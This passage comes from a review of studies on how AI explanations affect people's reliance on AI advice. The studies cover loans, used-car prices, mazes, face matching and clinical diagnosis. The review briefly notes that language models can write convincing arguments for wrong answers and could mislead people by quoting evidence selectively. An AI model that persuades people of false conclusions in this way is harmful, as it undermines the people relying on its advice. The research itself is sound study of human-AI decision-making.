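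Without feedback on whether the advice was right, people can't learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong advice, however many they read. A loan officer might notice that the model's explanations often mention a short credit history when it recommends refusal. To learn that the model gives credit history length too much weight, he would need to see that many of those applicants repaid their loans.

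Berger and colleagues used the same comparison as Vaccaro and colleagues, so a positive number means that people with AI beat the better of the two working alone:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability according to the statistical model. The estimated difference with and without feedback was 0.60 when people had explanations, but feedback showed no clear benefit when they had none. This is as expected if people need feedback to make use of explanations.

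The evidence is suggestive at best. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the interval for their effect includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other characteristics one at a time and still found effects in the same direction, but they acknowledge that only new experiments can show whether feedback was the cause.

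There is also some evidence against the idea. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy. But participants made only 20 decisions after practice, which may be too few to learn when a model goes wrong.

Berger and colleagues note that people learn poorly from delayed or noisy feedback. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Training on old applications could give the officer faster feedback, but the lender knows the outcome only for applicants it approved.

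### How trust can rise while accuracy barely changes

The correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 on the scale that Haag uses, more than four times the average gain in accuracy. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different studies and kinds of evidence. The figures are compatible, since more trust can improve accuracy only if it changes what people do in the right cases.

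People do not always act on their trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted an AI system more were more likely to follow its advice, but their trust was only weakly related to how often they used its explanations to decide (a correlation of 0.26). Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between trust and following advice were 0.4, and that explanations affected behaviour only through trust. The correlation between explainability and following advice would then be 0.08 (0.20 × 0.4), compared with 0.20 between explainability and trust.

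The remaining increase in trust may not improve decisions much. Trust questionnaires measure attitudes to a system as a whole, so a person who trusts the system more will probably accept more of its advice, whether right or wrong. Suppose explanations lead loan officers to accept two percentage points more of the right advice and two points more of the wrong advice. If 75% of the advice is right, their accuracy rises by one point. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a standardized gain of 0.1, about the same as Haag's average. If half the advice is wrong, their accuracy does not improve, however much more they trust the model.

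Greater trust may also make people less careful. In the same 2026 experiment, people who checked the evidence behind the AI's answers tended to trust the AI less, and one participant said they checked its claims because they did not trust it. An explanation that reassures such a person could remove their reason for checking.

People's confidence in their own decisions can also grow without a gain in accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose, but they got 48.8% right.

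In the hotel experiment, the highlighted words seem to have helped people use the AI's advice slightly better, yet the two groups reported almost identical trust in the AI. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

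## Why explanations can make people accept wrong advice

In several experiments, people who saw the reasons for a recommendation accepted more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. This may be part of why explanations improve accuracy so little on average, even though a loan officer, for example, should be better able to reject a bad recommendation after reading the reasons for it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, were among the first to show that explanations can make people accept wrong advice. They noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI was usually more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. They therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews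 were positive, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time.

The researchers recruited 1,626 people and analysed about 100 in each group. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly raise accuracy on any of the tasks.

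On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate even when the AI was wrong. The task probably explains the difference. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after every case whether they had answered correctly, so those who saw the AI fail on easy reviews may have stopped following its advice.

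*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a similar pattern with a much newer AI, GPT-5.1. In this experiment, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. The AI's advice was right for 12 of the 16 cars.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The rise in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the fall in the second could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). The explanations helped mainly because people followed a fairly accurate AI more often. They still accepted more than 60% of its wrong advice.

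### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is competent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but give no useful information, could still raise people's trust.

If people respond to how an explanation looks, its format should matter as well as its content. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Each person made 15 predictions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on 11 of them. Some saw no explanation. Others saw which facts about the student had mattered most to the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights in a table, as a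 bar chart or as text. All three formats gave the same kind of information.

When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, their odds of switching to its answer were 6.5 times as high with a text explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart. Highlights made no clear difference. These ratios are very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for text runs from 2.0 to 21.7. The people who saw text or charts also took part in a later round with a different AI model, so the format may not be the only cause.

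Spillner and colleagues also tested whether people read the explanations. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. But in that case the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and people generally spent about half as long on its advice when it agreed with them. The test shows that people skim explanations of advice they already accept, but they may read more carefully when an explanation could change their minds.

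In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 200 participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. The researchers altered some of the model's inputs so that it was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw SHAP attributions. After the last car, everyone rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

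Over the 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to wrong advice about once on average, and from a wrong answer to right advice only 0.6 times. Those who found the reasoning clearer tended to think the AI more competent (a coefficient of 0.796, where 0 would mean no link), and those who thought it more competent adopted more wrong advice (0.265). The product of the two coefficients, 0.211, is the estimated effect of perceived clarity on accepting wrong advice through trust in the AI's competence.

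### Leaving responsibility to the system

A loan officer who feels that the software is responsible for a decision has less reason to check it. Matschak and colleagues base this idea on psychological research in which people thought more carefully when they expected to have to justify their judgments. In their own data, participants who found the AI's reasoning clearer held it more responsible for the outcome (0.664), and those who held it more responsible adopted more wrong advice (0.327).

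The researchers combined these links to estimate how perceived clarity affects the adoption of wrong advice:

| Path | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Directly | – | −0.255 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

The negative number means that among people with the same trust and the same view of who was responsible, those who found the reasoning clearer adopted less of the wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that clear reasoning helps people judge advice, but that trust and a shift of responsibility more than cancel this benefit.

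The experiment can't show that participants' ratings influenced their decisions, because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random. The decisions may have influenced the ratings instead. One question asked whether the outcome was the "responsibility (contribution)" of the AI, and someone who had changed several answers on its advice could agree because it was true. The benefit of clarity appears only after statistical adjustment. Without that adjustment, people who found the reasoning clearer adopted slightly more wrong advice.

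The explanations themselves had little measurable effect. The correlation between seeing them and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200. A stronger test would vary how responsible people feel, for example by telling only some of them that they will have to defend their decisions, and then measure how much wrong advice they accept.

### Treating agreement as proof

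The car-price experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives much better evidence about another cause. The AI assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from details such as age and mileage, and once from both. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The separate verdicts agreed for half of the cars.

The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether to follow the advice, but it changed what they did:

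| | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree: right advice accepted | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree: wrong advice rejected | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagree: right advice accepted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree: wrong advice rejected | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People who could see that the verdicts agreed followed the advice more, and so caught fewer of its mistakes. Seeing them disagree had almost no effect, although the researchers had expected people to treat disagreement as a warning.

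Participants had some reason to be reassured by agreement. Two valuers who agree about a car are usually better evidence than one, but only if they work independently. Here the same model had produced both verdicts, so the same error about what cars are worth could have affected both. Participants could not discover that the agreement was uninformative, because they never learned which of their decisions were right.

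The size of the effect is uncertain, because the verdicts agreed on only eight of the cars that the AI got wrong. Showing the separate verdicts still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the cars where they agreed, because most of the extra advice that people accepted was right.

A loan officer could make the same mistake with explanations. If LIME and SHAP both attribute a refusal to missed payments, their agreement is some evidence that the model relied on missed payments, but not that the applicant would have defaulted.

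### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how something works better than they do, which psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) suspect that interactive explanations, which let people ask questions, strengthen this illusion. They had hoped such explanations would help people judge an AI's advice.

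The study's 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. The first group saw no explanations. The second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the application to see what the AI would do. The third could get the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing questions from a menu. The fourth group's chatbot also highlighted the facts that people had said mattered most to them. The fifth group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which ran the same explanation tools and put the results into words.

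The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, relative AI reliance for adopting right advice and relative self-reliance for resisting wrong advice.

| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 min |
| Chatbot with menu | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 min |
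| Chatbot using people's own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 assistant | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 min |

Every group with explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less than the group without them, and the group with the GPT-4 assistant resisted it least. Only the group with the menu chatbot adopted correct advice significantly more often. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The rates are rough because each person saw only three wrong recommendations, but the fall in resistance from 0.57 to 0.11 is too large to dismiss.

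The evidence that an illusion of understanding caused this fall is weaker. People who felt they understood the AI better tended to overrely on it more. To test their actual understanding, He and colleagues compared the three facts each person named as most important to their decision with SHAP's ranking of what mattered to the AI. Among the groups given explanations, the GPT-4 group's choices matched that ranking least. But this test is indirect, because someone can know what a model relied on and still base their own decision on other facts.

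The GPT-4 group's trust ratings fit the theory less well. People in the other three groups with explanations found the AI significantly more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did. The GPT-4 group did not, although it resisted wrong advice least. Its members may have given in to fluent answers or been tired after an hour. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up to their preregistered comparisons.

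Hong and Roth found more direct evidence. Their volunteers became much more confident that they understood GPT-4 after reading its explanations, but their predictions of its answers hardly improved. However, they were predicting a model's answers, not deciding whether to take its advice. Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between people's opinions and their performance in a task using beer reviews. When a researcher had chosen which phrases to highlight, 70% of people called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

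### Good arguments for wrong answers

If an attribution is faithful to a model that is making a mistake, it may reveal the mistake. A written explanation is often an argument for the answer, and a skilled writer can argue for a wrong one. For the logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one of the researchers explained the right answers by shortening the explanations in a test-preparation book. The book did not explain the wrong answers, so the researcher wrote arguments for them in the same style. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it, and they did worse than people who saw only the AI's choice and its confidence.

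Language models can produce such arguments for any answer they give. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Effective praise names a specific achievement and the effort behind it, instead of just saying "good job". Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 people recruited online then judged the same kind of praise. Each person judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each of four kinds of AI help. The AI was wrong on four examples in every 20.

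The table shows how often people gave the wrong answer.

| What people saw | Tutors, AI wrong | Others, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Others, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| AI's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

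Written reasons led people to make more mistakes when the AI was wrong and fewer when it was right (p = 0.004 for both). Highlighted words had no significant effect in either case. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, although people took several seconds longer on each example with an explanation.

These figures can make explanations look more harmful than they were, because Chen and colleagues count every mistake on the examples that the AI got wrong as overreliance. People made mistakes on more than half of those examples with no AI at all. Much of the increase with AI came from seeing its verdict. Among the people recruited online, the verdict raised the error rate on these examples by 22 percentage points, and adding written reasons raised it by another 4. Among tutors, the increases were 14 and 9 points.

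In Spillner and colleagues' data too, text had a clear effect on people's decisions while highlights did not. Text gives people a conclusion, whereas highlights only mark words or facts they can already see. But Bansal and colleagues found that, on beer reviews, highlights alone made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

Explanations that use pictures may be more persuasive than text when people are judging images. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Morrison and colleagues in which people made visual decisions with an AI whose explanations were sometimes wrong. Misleading images often persuaded people more than misleading text, and combining them could mislead people further. People were more likely to question the AI when its image and text contradicted each other. When the AI's answer was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to make sense of the explanation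 and did not immediately doubt the answer. Similarly, a loan officer who reads an odd reason for a refusal may think of a better one and let the refusal stand.

### Whether professionals do better

Professionals should be harder to mislead, because they know which reasons make sense. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at American hospitals. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

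Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with AI predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model, for instance, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. Alone, clinicians were 73.0% accurate, and their accuracy changed as follows:

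| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for their effect runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit.

The heatmaps showed the biased model's faults. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlights bones outside the lungs, because bone density reveals a patient's age, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour comments that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. They know that pneumonia is in the lungs, but they may have thought the heatmap was imprecise rather than realizing that the model was using the wrong evidence.

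Unlike the written reasons in the tutoring experiment, the heatmaps did not clearly make wrong advice more persuasive. The difference may be due to the participants' expertise or to the kind of explanation, since a heatmap contains no argument for a diagnosis. The studies also measured different things. Jabbour and colleagues report diagnostic accuracy, which can stay about the same while some people become more sceptical of the AI and others less.

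Explanations also had little effect in a smaller experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the last gain was not significant. These averages don't show whether the maps made the surgeons accept more of the AI's mistakes. The experiment appears in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

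The tutoring experiment can't show how real expertise affects people's response to explanations. Chen and colleagues call the tutors experts, but without AI they were 69.6% accurate, compared with 71.4% for people recruited online. When shown only the AI's verdict, the tutors seemed more independent, making fewer mistakes than the online group when the AI was wrong but more when it was right. Either group would have been 80% accurate if they had always followed the AI.

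Experience with AI, which is different from knowledge of the task, may affect how people respond to written reasons. Spillner and colleagues compared participants who said they had experience with AI to those who said they had none. The table shows how often each group switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

| Explanation | Experience with AI | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
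|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text | Yes | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart | Yes | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without experience with AI followed the text almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Those with experience were more sceptical of the text in both cases, and somewhat better at telling when it was wrong. But bar charts with the same kind of information misled experienced people more often than they helped them. Spillner and colleagues report these rates only as a description of small subgroups, and people who have used AI may also differ from others in age or education.

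## What helps people reject wrong advice

A loan officer who can check a recommendation in a few seconds has little reason to take it on trust. If checking takes as long as assessing the application from scratch, he may accept the recommendation unchecked. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) treat overreliance as a choice, though often not a conscious one, rather than an unavoidable bias. People can do the task alone, check the advice or accept it unchecked, and they tend to choose whichever option seems most worth the effort. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task and when mistakes matter to the person.

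On this account, many earlier explanations failed because they didn't make the AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging whether a review is positive is so easy that highlighted words hardly help. The law school questions that Bansal and colleagues used are hard, but following a written argument about the answer is hard too.

### Mazes of different sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored on their own in a pilot. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

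The first experiment had 340 participants. The table shows how much the highlighted route reduced overreliance compared with the answer alone.

| Size of maze | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The estimates appear to be on a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer on the largest mazes were nearly six times as high without the route as with it. The route made no clear difference on the smaller mazes.

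People who saw the route also got more of the largest mazes right. If the route had only made them warier of the AI, they would also have rejected more of its right answers, which made up 80% of the total. So they probably got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The explanation also had to be easy to use. In the second experiment, some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to match to the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the third experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. But each person saw only three wrong answers. Software that can detect and mark such a mistake could also correct it.

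In the fourth experiment, 114 participants accepted fewer wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the fifth, 76 people could earn 100 credits by solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits if they also saw its route. They gave up about 17 more credits for the route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

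Incentives had a similar effect in another study, which used logic puzzles. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that rewards and feedback together raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. People still followed more than half of the faulty advice.

Professionals usually have more at stake than fifty cents, but may have less time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of predictions about individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

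### Checking the answer itself

In mazes, an explanation can prove the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person with AI do better than either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. The paper compares the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

Two tasks illustrate the argument, both with highlighted text as the explanation. In one, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so. The reader can check the answer from that sentence alone.

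In the other example, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain this praise, which may well have led the AI to its answer, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone checking the answer can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, which they would have to do without the AI anyway. This may be why highlighted words did not make people significantly more accurate on beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

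Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people check an answer. The highlights in the film review could be faithful and still not help a reader check the answer. If a language model had learned Einstein's birthplace in training and looked up the sentence only afterwards, the sentence would be an unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer, but it would still show that the answer was right.

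To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 results from published experiments:

| | Person with AI beat both alone | Person with AI did not |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 3 | 21 |

In the three exceptions, people with AI also did better than either people or the AI alone when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced them. The first row has only five results, and those tasks may have differed from the rest in other ways.

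An explanation may also let people verify only part of an answer. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit proves that people can reach it but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that a single route would not help much, but that routes to all three exits would.

When people can fully verify answers, even a poor AI is useful. Suppose a person sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right half the time, while the AI is right 10% of the time. If she can recognise the AI's right answers and sorts the rest herself, her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%.

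A loan officer can't verify an AI's prediction that an applicant will default. He can check her income against her payslips, but the default hasn't happened yet. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower defaults and the other repays. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although he had no way to tell them apart.

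They therefore propose *strategy-graded reliance*, which counts reliance as appropriate if a person follows the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than the person is. By this standard, an explanation could still help a loan officer if it showed which kinds of application the model handles badly.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people form a general idea of how good the AI is and rarely weigh each explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, they borrowed a technique from medicine called *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts quick judgments at the moment of decision. For example, a doctor might have to go through a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

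The experiment had 199 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The cognitive forcing designs showed these only on request, after the participant had made a first decision, or after a 30-second wait.

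The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing lowered the acceptance rate for wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on the meals with wrong suggestions than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. One of them asks people to decide before they see the advice. This is also the standard way to measure reliance, so many experiments may have made people think harder than they would at work.

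Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. This loss was smaller than the gain when the AI was wrong, but that doesn't prove people became better at judging advice. They may just have followed their own opinions more often.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought, which psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, only those who enjoy it more became significantly better with the forcing designs at choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. This was also the only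 group that trusted and liked the designs significantly less. A lender that used such designs might therefore meet the most resistance from the loan officers who would benefit most.

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar, and found that partial explanations reduced overreliance. This could still fit the cost-benefit account, even though an incomplete explanation presumably makes checking harder. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing works because relying on the AI then takes more effort, and a partial explanation might have the same effect.

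### Showing advice late or only after a disagreement

Delaying advice may also lead people to reject it when it is right. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 80, 77 and 86 people recruited online. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

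In the first experiment, participants saw the model's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They asked for it on 27% of those pairs. They were more likely to follow the verdict when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Having to ask made participants less accurate when the model was right and did not make them significantly more accurate when it was wrong.

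In the second experiment, the verdict was always visible, but for half of the pairs a score showing how similar the faces were appeared only if people asked for it. They asked on 13% of those pairs, and followed the verdict less often when they did. The researchers think people asked when they already doubted the verdict. Their doubts made them less accurate when the verdict was right, and any gain in accuracy when it was wrong was too small to distinguish from chance.

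Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. In these two experiments, people seem to have become more cautious without becoming better at judging the advice.

The third experiment fits this conclusion less well. In one of its designs, people first decided alone and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their decision. The table shows their mistakes as a share of all decisions.

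| | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Agreed with a wrong verdict without seeing it | – | 1.92% |
| All mistakes | 7.70% | 6.83% |

With selective advice, people rejected fewer right verdicts and accepted fewer of the wrong verdicts they saw. But when they made the same mistake as the model, nothing prompted them to look again. Including those cases, their final answers matched a wrong verdict in 2.82% of decisions, compared with 2.12% when they always saw the verdict. The difference in total mistakes was not significant.

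People in this experiment could tell good advice from bad to some extent. When the verdict contradicted them, they switched to it 59% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 84% of the time if it was wrong. These rates are the relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. They add up to 143%, compared with the 100% expected from someone who can't judge advice. It is unknown whether selective advice improved this ability, because the researchers didn't record people's first decisions when the verdict was always visible.

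Each person saw only three wrong predictions in each part of this experiment, and none of the experiments specifically recruited people who match faces for a living. Kokje and colleagues note that doing this work regularly does not make people better at it, but that regular use of an AI aid might change how they respond to the aid. They also note that the best design depends on the model. If a model is far more accurate than people, rejecting its correct advice may do more harm than accepting its occasional mistakes.

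### Giving people the evidence

For factual questions, a system can show people the documents behind its answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people recruited online to check eight claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same page with a click. One group saw no further explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's uncertainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

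Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling the two apart. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants without explanations were the most likely to open both documents every time, which suggests that the others sometimes treated an explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

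Warren and colleagues conclude that the evidence helped people judge the AI's answers. This is plausible and fits Fok and Weld's argument, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment as a chapter, so it isn't independent support.

Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could persuade people of something false by quoting evidence selectively, especially from long documents. They also expect that experts might use explanations differently from the online participants.

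### Sources, uncertainty and inconsistencies

Many chatbots link to their sources instead of showing the evidence on the page. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers listed sources. But participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen sources with correct information, and Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than what people read in them. If so, the benefit might disappear when a chatbot cites a reputable page that doesn't support its answer.

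In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." also reduced overreliance. In both cases, people may simply have followed less advice, whether right or wrong.

In the fact-checking experiment, people used 63% of the verdicts when the model's certainty was high and 47% when it was low. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that verdicts with low certainty were right as often as the others. Showing the model's certainty as a percentage therefore made people more cautious without helping them find the mistakes. A display of uncertainty can help people find mistakes only if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Explaining the uncertainty in words did not help either, and some participants found those explanations contradictory or confusing.

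Visible inconsistencies may be more useful because they can show people where to look. Some participants in the fact-checking experiment noticed that an explanation did not match the evidence, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Warren and colleagues also cite earlier work in which pointing out inconsistencies in an AI's output helped reduce overreliance.

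People don't always treat an inconsistency as a warning. In the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1, participants who saw that the AI's two verdicts disagreed were no better at rejecting its wrong advice. The disagreement showed that one verdict must be wrong, but not which one. By contrast, when an explanation misquotes a document, a reader who has the document can see exactly what is wrong.
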